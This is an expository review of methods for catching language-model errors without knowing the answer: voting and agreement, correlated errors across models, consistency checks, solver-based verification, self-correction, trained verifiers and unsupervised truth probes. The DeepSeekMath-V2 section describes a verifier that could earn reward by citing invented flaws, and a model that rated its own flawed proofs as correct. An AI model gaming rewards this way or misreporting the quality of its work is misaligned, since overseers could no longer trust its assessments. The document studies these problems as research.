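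In a comparison on matched questions, asking GPT-4.1 mini for a chain of thought cut its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. This is compatible with Althoubi's finding that chains of thought make wrong answers match each other more often, because chains of thought also make wrong answers rarer.

Agreement was a better signal on AIME, where the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.59. One likely reason is that mistakes on an AIME problem can lead to hundreds of different numbers, whereas a four-option question has only three wrong answers, so mistakes on it often coincide.

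Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models avoided option D, whatever it contained. The wording of the prompt may matter too. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of participants who had put the same GPQA question to GPT-4.1 mini, each with a prompt they wrote themselves. Their majority answers differed 40% of the time, and 17% of the time even when agreement had reached 98%. So a user who gets the same answer in all fifty runs might get a different one from fifty runs of a reworded prompt.

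Results for later models are mixed. Ding asked three Claude models 48 of the GPQA questions, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers, with a rank correlation of 0.74, the highest in the study. These samples are small, and a few GPQA questions seem to have the wrong answer in the key, which makes high-agreement errors look more common than they are.

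Agreement looks more informative when measured by how often a question the model got right had higher agreement than one it got wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) puts this figure at about 90% for five answers from the small model GPT-5 nano. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, it ranged from 61% to 85%. Agreement is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but its strength varies too much between models and subjects for agreement to be converted directly into a probability of being right.

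Agreement among answers is more dependable as a way to save computing. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped drawing answers once a consensus formed needed about 20 answers per question instead of 50, with no loss of accuracy.

### Different models, same mistakes

A model from another company may not give an independent opinion. Ding found 15 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as their separate habits would predict. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 10 out of 14. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 out of 12, which could be chance.

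Larger groups have the same problem. In Kohli's study, nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, voted on pairs of answers, and their votes were worth about two independent ones. They did hardly better when deciding, for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the most common choice among 100 human annotators.

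The nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that the majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

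All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time. The gap between these figures somewhat overstates the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed, and siding with the minority of annotators on such a pair is not clearly a mistake.

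Chen tested a much larger and more recent group, 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured how often every model got the same question wrong. Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, must fail on those questions because none of the answers is right. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, so no such method could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

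The correlation between pairs of models, which the formula for effective votes uses, cannot reveal this ceiling. Suppose three models answer four questions. Each gets two wrong, and every pair of models is wrong together on exactly one question. These facts fit two quite different situations:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some model is always right | A and B wrong | A and C wrong | B and C wrong | None wrong |
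| All fail on question 1 | A, B and C wrong | A wrong | B wrong | C wrong |

The pairwise correlations are identical, but all three models fail together only in the second row. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.3% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the actual rate. Some problems seem to make every model fail for reasons that pairwise correlations don't capture.

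The form of a question matters as much as its subject. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions and found none that every model got wrong, probably because with so many models and only four options, some model will pick the right answer. When Chen removed the options from the same questions and had the models write their own answers, every model got the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%) wrong.

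### Does it help to pick a different kind of model?

People who use one model to check another often choose models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how much this helps, using 15 models whose weights anyone can download. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, then the share of false claims that both accept is

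p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Those correlations would raise the 4% to 9.8% and 8.2%. In practice, mixing families helped less than this, lowering shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it didn't help.

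This is because the first term of the formula depends only on how accurate the models are, so mixing families does not reduce it. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than one less closely related to the first. Gorbett and colleagues also looked at the models' own yes-or-no answers, after correcting for a tendency to answer yes. Among claims that both models in a typical pair accepted, the share that was false ranged from under 3% to 37%, depending on the dataset.

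### When a panel beats a trained verifier

Cross-model agreement can still be very useful, and the best evidence comes from a comparison with verifiers, which are models trained to judge solutions. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. One way was to have verifiers read the solutions, with some verifiers scoring every step. Another was to have a panel of models from different developers each solve the problem once, independently and without seeing the solutions. The panel's most common answer then decided which solution to pick.

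| How the answer was chosen | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the twelve solutions | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Best step-by-step verifier | 94.6% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
| Best verifier of whole solutions | 95.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| Panel of different models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

The panel came first or tied for first on every test, without any training. On MATH-500, its lead over the step-by-step verifiers is unlikely to be chance, but its lead over the best verifier could be. Its lead over the best step-by-step verifier on GPQA could also be chance, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The GPQA scores are strangely low. Guessing would give 25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in Liu's panel pool, got 63% of Ding's GPQA questions right.

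The panel succeeds when its members' wrong answers differ. Suppose four models all get a question wrong, and one wrong answer is especially tempting. If each model has a 50% chance of giving that answer, all four will agree on it once in 16 times. If the chance is 10%, they will do so once in 10,000 times. Liu found that in competition mathematics, panels agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 0.4% of MATH-500 problems and no AIME problems. They did so for 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of those in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with ten options per question.

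How often a unanimous answer is right depends on the subject. Four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time. Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. Liu found that the unanimous errors on GPQA came from habits that all the models had learned, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

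This also reconciles Liu's results with Chen's. On about one MATH-500 problem in twenty, all 67 of Chen's models failed, but models that fail on an open-ended problem usually give different answers, and their disagreement is a sign that the answers may be wrong. On multiple-choice questions, a large group will nearly always include a model that picks the right option, but the models that are wrong are more likely to agree with one another.

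Polling different models improves accuracy more than sampling one model repeatedly. In Liu's tests, errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. On AIME 2024, a vote over 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, while a vote over single answers from four models was right 70% of the time. Adding better models can account for part of such a gap, but Liu also found an advantage of 12 to 17 percentage points when the models had the same accuracy. However, a group of models does not reliably beat its best member. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models, and on a hard test their majority votes were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Someone who knows which model is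 best for a subject is often better off using only that model.

### Fixed preferences and unsettled answers

A model can give the same wrong answer fifty times for two reasons. It may be very likely to give that answer to the question, so independent samples keep producing it. Or the answers in one run of fifty may match more often than the model's usual answer rates predict, perhaps because a particular prompt pushed them all toward the same answer.

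Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers in Ding's data could come from the model's fixed preference for certain wrong answers. For each question, they measured the model's preferences among the wrong answers in other runs of fifty answers, then simulated new runs by drawing answers independently according to those preferences. If the simulated wrong majorities were as large as the real ones, a fixed preference would be enough to explain them. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the real agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

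They repeated the analysis on five newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and a fixed preference reproduced practically all of the wrong agreement on both tests. The newer models always received the same prompt, whereas Ding's participants had each written their own, so differences between prompts could explain the remaining wrong agreement in the GPT-4.1 data. The two groups of models also differ in other ways, and the study cannot establish which difference matters. It also does not explain where the preferences come from.

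A model can also repeat an answer several times before changing it. To save computation, some software interrupts a long chain of thought at intervals, asks for the current answer, and stops the reasoning once several replies match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested this on small reasoning models in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. On one problem, a model gave the wrong answer, 37, at ten interruptions in a row, but reached the correct answer, 46, when it was not interrupted. Across 1,500 runs of this model, the first answer given three times in a row was right about half the time, while the final answer was right 91% of the time.

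Replies requested early in the reasoning depended heavily on the wording of the request. Mo and colleagues gave a model two differently worded requests at the same point in its reasoning. The replies differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 16% in the final third. Two annotators also examined 134 cases in which the replies had agreed on a wrong answer. The model had not yet converged on that answer in 56.7% of these cases and had settled on it in 24.6%. The remaining 18.7% were side effects of the request's format. These shares describe interruptions of a single chain of thought, so they cannot be combined with Zhang and colleagues' percentages, which describe completed answers.

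Waiting for more matching replies helped but reduced the savings from stopping early. Mo and colleagues set standards for accuracy and savings in advance, and none of the 3,520 stopping rules they tried met them. A rule that required twelve matching replies stopped 216 runs at an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of those runs, the rule kept a wrong answer that the model would have corrected, and in only 16 did it keep a right answer that the model would have replaced with a wrong one.

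### How many outside checks break a wrong consensus?

When AI agents share information, a wrong consensus can also sustain itself. If most entries in a shared record are wrong, agents that trust the majority will soon overwrite a corrected entry. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) calculates how many outside checks it takes to escape such a consensus. In the model, the record has 16 slots, each holding one of two values, and 14 are wrong at the start. At an ordinary step, an agent reads three randomly chosen entries and writes the majority value into a random slot. A check instead writes the true value into a random slot.

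Copying the majority tends to spread the error when more than eight slots are wrong and to remove it when fewer are. Some checks land on slots that are already correct, so after K checks in a row the expected number of wrong slots is 14 × (15/16)ᴷ, which first falls below eight at the ninth check. But nine checks leave the number of wrong slots so close to eight that the record ends up entirely correct only 52% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 23 checks.

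The timing of checks also matters in this model. Gupta compared three schedules for 12 checks in 128 steps. On average, 30% of the slots were wrong at the end if all the checks came first, 46% if they came last and 69% if they were evenly spread. Evenly spread checks do badly because the agents can undo each correction before the next check. In a very large group, a well-established wrong majority persists indefinitely if checks make up less than one ninth of all steps, and 12 in 128 is below that.

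Gupta then tried the three schedules with real models as the agents, running each schedule 18 times per model. GPT-4.1 mini followed the majority almost perfectly, and its results were in the predicted order, with 34% of slots wrong after early checks, 46% after late ones and 60% after spread-out ones. GPT-4.1 nano followed the majority only loosely and did best with late checks, which the agents had no time to undo before the final count. None of the differences Gupta tested was large enough to rule out chance, so the case for checking early depends on the calculation. The agents also saw only one another's entries, so the experiment measured how errors spread, not how well models weigh new evidence.

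The checker needs far fewer checks if it can choose where to write. Sixteen checks correct the whole record if they never visit the same slot twice, and if the checker can write to every slot at once, one lookup of the true value is enough.

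## Can contradictions expose an AI's errors when nobody knows the answer?

If a model gives two contradictory answers, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can know this without knowing the right answer. But a model that never contradicts itself may still make errors, because consistent answers can all be wrong.

A model's forecasts can contradict each other. Suppose it gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.55. Treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if it wins. Someone who buys both bets pays 1.15 and gets back 1, because exactly one bet must win, so they lose 0.15 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when it breaks the rules of probability. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 don't allow one, but they are still a bad forecast if the event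 never happens, and comparing the two numbers won't reveal that.

### Tests for systems that people cannot judge

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using contradictions to test systems whose answers are too difficult for people to check. The tester needs a rule that the correct answers must obey, even if nobody knows those answers. For example, a football team can't be more likely to win a tournament than to get through its group stage. The tester asks the system related questions and looks for answers that break the rule. A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one.

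Chess engines play far better than people, so no person can say exactly how good a difficult position is. But even a beginner can see that rotating a board without pawns leaves the players' chances unchanged. Fluri and colleagues tested the engine Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to 0% after Black played the engine's recommended move.

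Letting the engine search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of violations by a factor of 3 to 6.6. However, a program designed to search for violations found up to nine times as many large ones as random testing did. Rare failures can therefore be easy to find with a deliberate search.

The language models of 2023 were much less consistent. The table shows how often their forecasts strongly violated four rules (by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

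| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes's rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Later models do better on simple rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models scored very well on two of them, which cover mutually exclusive outcomes and outcomes that imply others. But improving on one rule may not help with the rest. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, strong violations of the negation rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%.

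Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records and altered versions of them. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. They think this rate was fairly low because each record contained only a few facts, which made it easy to apply a simple rule. The model could apply such a rule consistently even if the rule were legally unsound.

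### How closely does consistency track accuracy?

A consistency test would be more useful if it also predicted how often a system is right. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied ten rules to forecasts from models of that year, on questions with known outcomes. They counted a violation if it was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke the rules 18% to 66% of the time, depending on the rule and the set of questions.

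They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. Violations of a rule about conditional probability predicted accuracy best. Under this rule, the chance of rain times the chance of a flood if it rains must equal the chance of both. These violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that broke this rule more badly were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

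Consistency scores for all ten rules together had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the Brier score, partly because better models are better at both tasks. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge test had weaker correlations, at 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency may carry some extra information about forecasting. Paleka and colleagues tested too few forecasters to be sure.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a larger gap between models when they asked 15 of them to predict share prices. They measured incoherence as the largest profit per unit staked that a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Staking a third of a unit on each of the two ranges and a third against the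 combined range guarantees a profit of about 0.011 units.

The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. Even so, the models ranked very similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Forecasts were less coherent when the prompt included the company's name or a news headline, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold.

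Making a model more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit under a chosen rule. The adjusted forecasts followed that rule better, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent with the other rules. A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass seven of the ten tests. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), checking a model's answers to related questions against one another raised their joint consistency score by 0.30 to 0.35 on a 0-to-1 scale, but accuracy on individual questions changed little.

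Training on real outcomes may work better. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 experiment in which rewarding a model for forecasts that came true also reduced its consistency violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests. Consistency therefore seems more useful for measuring a forecaster than as a training goal.

### Errors that leave no contradiction

Contradictions can also reveal mistakes that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models to judge opposite statements separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one of these is true, so if both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake, and we can tell without doing the arithmetic. But if both wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent and look like agreement on the truth.

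Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. If they also both accept the true statement in six of those ten, contradictions reveal six of the ten shared errors. In the experiments, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. Contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% of the claims two models both accepted were false, while the true share was up to 37%. Gorbett and colleagues note that a model trained to treat opposite statements consistently would rarely contradict itself, so this test would miss nearly all its errors. The test therefore becomes weaker as models become more consistent, even if they don't become more accurate.

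Models can also miss contradictions in the material they are given. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory descriptions of where objects were on a map. GPT-4o noticed the contradiction 15% of the time and o4-mini 99% of the time. Models catch more contradictions when asked to check for them. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) planted contradictions in tax cases. The four most accurate models declined to answer at most 15% of the contradictory cases when asked to solve them, but found 75% to 83% when asked to check for contradictions.

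Running each model three times and looking for disagreement flagged only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. The comparison somewhat disadvantages this method, because four of the six models ran with settings that make repeated answers nearly identical. Still, a model can give the same answer three times without reporting that the facts of the case conflict.

### Checking each step with a solver

A program can also check whether each step of a single argument follows from what came before. In *VERICOT* (2025), Feng, Weir and colleagues do this for ordinary prose. They use a language model to translate sentences into first-order logic, a formal language with precise versions of words such as "and", "not" and "every". A *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then checks the logic.

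Suppose a document says that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, Bob. A model has to say whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and its chain of thought includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". VeriCoT handles this step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18.
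2. The solver tests whether the formula contradicts the statements already accepted or follows from them. Here it does neither, because those statements give Charlie's year of birth but don't connect it with his age.
3. A language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the document or common sense. It proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.
4. The solver confirms that the premise is consistent with the earlier statements and that the step now follows. Both join the list of accepted statements.

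Another language model can then judge whether each premise is acceptable. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies follows from the document's rule and the earlier steps.

A step can fail in three ways. It is a *contradiction* if it conflicts with accepted statements, as "Charlie does not qualify" would. It is *ungrounded* if VeriCoT can't find premises that support it, which was the most common failure. It is *untranslatable* if VeriCoT can't express it in the logic. The first two are easy to confuse. The step "Charlie is at most 15" would strictly be ungrounded, because the premise about age only limits Charlie's age to 18, which is compatible with his being 15. Feng and colleagues write that it would contradict that premise.

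Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The fourth column of the table follows from the other three.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among those that failed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45% | 94% | 61% | 76% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25% | 84% | 80% | 81% |
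| SARA (tax law) | 15% | 87% | 79% | 80% |

On logic puzzles, which state all their rules, passing the check was strong evidence that the answer was right. In medicine and tax law, it was much weaker evidence, and most of the reasoning chains that failed still led to correct answers.

When Claude revised its failed chains using the solver's feedback, the share of chains that passed rose by 8 to 15 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on the logic puzzles and rose by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two datasets. As with forecasts, consistency improved much more than accuracy.

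The solver's verdict is a proof about the formulas, but it doesn't guarantee that the formulas match the original sentences or that the premises are true. In the tax cases, the judging model rated 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

### Do a model's diagnoses follow from its findings?

Radiology reports suit this kind of check because they usually separate the findings (what the radiologist sees) from the impression (the diagnosis). *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the diagnoses in AI-written chest X-ray reports follow from the findings in the same reports. GPT-5.2 turned clinical guidelines into logical rules, which clinicians corrected. A smaller language model then marked each possible finding as present or absent, counting anything the report didn't mention as absent.

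To check a diagnosis, the solver tests whether the findings and the rules could all be true while the diagnosis is false. If so, the diagnosis is *unsupported*; otherwise, it is *supported*. A diagnosis is *missed* if it follows from the findings but the report leaves it out. For example, a report might describe a blunted angle at the edge of the lung, a sign of fluid around the lung, but never mention the fluid.

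Singh and colleagues audited seven models on five sets of X-rays and found that they failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-8B rarely stated an unsupported diagnosis but often missed ones that its own findings implied. Llava-Vicuna-7B did badly on both measures. The size of these differences is hard to judge because the paper gives two sets of scores that should be equal by its definitions but are far apart.

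On the two datasets with known diagnoses, deleting unsupported diagnoses raised the share of diagnoses that were correct for all seven models, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points. The share of real conditions that the reports identified fell by 1 to 9 points, because some of the deleted diagnoses were correct.

The check can't detect a false finding. If a model reports a blunted angle that isn't in the image, the diagnosis of fluid follows from that finding and passes the check. Singh and colleagues rely on the radiologist to confirm the findings. Detecting such mistakes automatically requires evidence from outside the report. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a system that compares a report with evidence from the image. It classified 98.5% of test cases correctly, while systems given only one of the two scored 50%, no better than guessing.

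### Can a model correct itself?

A model might not need an outside checker if it could review its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, probably because being asked to look for problems led it to switch to other plausible options.

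Self-correction had produced large gains in earlier experiments, but their software used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the mathematics problems with this help, but its accuracy fell slightly without it.

Later evidence is mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction improved accuracy even without outside feedback, especially on complex tasks, although the gains were steadier when models could consult outside sources. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer within a chain of thought. More than 90% of their further checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

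A model that is usually right can lose accuracy by reviewing its answers, because it has few mistakes to fix and many correct answers that it might change. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model got 94% of 500 mathematics problems right and corrected 16.7% of its errors, or about five out of 30. Reviewing every answer would raise its accuracy only if it made fewer than about five of its 470 correct answers wrong. The weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, perhaps because they were easier to find, but the difference could be chance because the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors.

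### Where trained verifiers get their standards

Developers can also train a model to find mistakes. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two such methods, SCoRe and S²R. Both use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, so what the model learns depends on who or what decides which outputs are good.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. A model wrote proofs for competition problems, and experts scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier had to describe any flaws in a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ the prediction.

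Under this reward, a verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. Experts therefore also rated the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used these ratings to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the flaws the verifier cites are real and justify the score. Adding the meta-verifier's assessment to the reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.

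They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Without special training, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to proof quality and 0.24 to self-assessment quality, so the model received more reward for reporting a mistake than for hiding it.

As the proofs became harder, expert scoring became too slow. In the last two rounds of training, software replaced the experts. It collected many verifier reports on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every criticism. A proof received a low score if enough reports gave it that score for reasons that passed this check. If no valid criticism was found, it received a 1. A flaw that the verifier missed in every report would therefore enter the training data in a proof marked correct. Shao and colleagues checked the automatic scores and found they agreed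 well with expert judgement.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. People set the original standard and experts graded these final proofs, but the system learned to apply that standard to many proofs that no person had scored.

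A verifier can also guide an argument while a model is writing it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines two verifiers. One, an existing model trained on labelled solutions, estimates whether the next step is correct. The other estimates whether the argument so far is likely to lead to the right answer. To train the second, the researchers had a model complete unfinished solutions to mathematics problems ten times each, then used an answer key to count how many of the ten reached the right answer.

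At each step, a small language model proposes up to five continuations, one at a time. The software accepts a continuation with a probability that depends on both verifiers' estimates. It repeats the process to produce five complete arguments and chooses their most common answer. On five reasoning tests, the best version of this method was right 63.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.7% for the best alternative and 56.2% for a majority vote over 25 unguided answers.

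Accepting continuations at random keeps the method from relying too heavily on the verifiers. A stricter method that always kept the steps the first verifier rated highest raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 70.6% for a single unguided answer to 77.4%. But it lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 44.8% on science questions, which differ from the verifier's mathematical training data. On those questions, searching harder for arguments that the verifier approved of mostly turned up arguments it was wrong to approve.

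## Can a model be trained on its own coherence instead of human labels?

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learned what counts as a good proof from experts' scores. Other researchers have tried to train models without such labels. People make mistakes when labeling data, and on hard enough questions they may not be able to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. A model that learns from their labels can pick up both faults. Consistency is an attractive substitute because a computer can measure it on any number of questions.

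### Looking for truth inside the network

The first well-known attempt looked at a model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. A model may write a falsehood because it is imitating text that contains one, even though its activations carry information about the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find this information using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, has three steps:

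1. Write out a yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone no longer separates them.
3. Train a *probe*, a simple function that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the text is true.

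If the probe gives p⁺ to the "Yes" version and p⁻ to the "No" version, its penalty for that question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The total penalty is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, and zero for 1 and 0. It is also zero for 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the more accurate one, which they could identify only because they had the right answers. They also outlined a way to choose between the readings without labels, using statements joined by "and".

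The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero penalty by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, instead of truth. A probe that outputs 1 and 0 for questions with the property, and 0 and 1 for the rest, is perfectly consistent and confident. The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them.

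Experiments showed that probes trained for consistency often find a feature other than the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The researchers conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. A simpler method, which looks only for the direction in which the paired activations differ most, was about 97% as effective as contrast-consistent search, so the consistency requirement may have contributed very little.

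### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement closer to what philosophers mean by coherence. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), uses a pretrained model to label a large set of claims true or false, and looks for labels that support one another. It gives each possible set of labels a score,

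U = α·P − I.

P is *mutual predictability*. The software hides one claim's label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the results. I is the number of contradictions between labels, according to a rule that the researchers supply, such as "two different answers to one problem can't both be true". α sets the relative weight of P and I.

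Suppose the only two claims are 17 + 25 = 42 and 17 + 25 = 32. The table uses invented probabilities, natural logarithms and α = 1.

| Label on "42" | Label on "32" | Probability of each label, given the other | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0.90 and 0.90 | −0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| False | True | 0.75 and 0.75 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| False | False | 0.10 and 0.25 | −3.69 | 0 | −3.69 |
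| True | True | 0.25 and 0.10 | −3.69 | 1 | −4.69 |

The correct labels score highest, but the completely inverted ones score almost as high. Adding more sums doesn't necessarily widen the gap. After enough examples in which correct sums are labeled "False" and wrong ones "True", a capable model can infer that the labels are swapped and predict the next one correctly. The correct labels score higher mainly because people usually call correct sums true in the text the model learned from. The consistency rule can also help. If a problem has three conflicting answers, inverting the correct labels marks two of them true, which the rule forbids.

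With thousands of claims, there are far too many possible sets of labels to score them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
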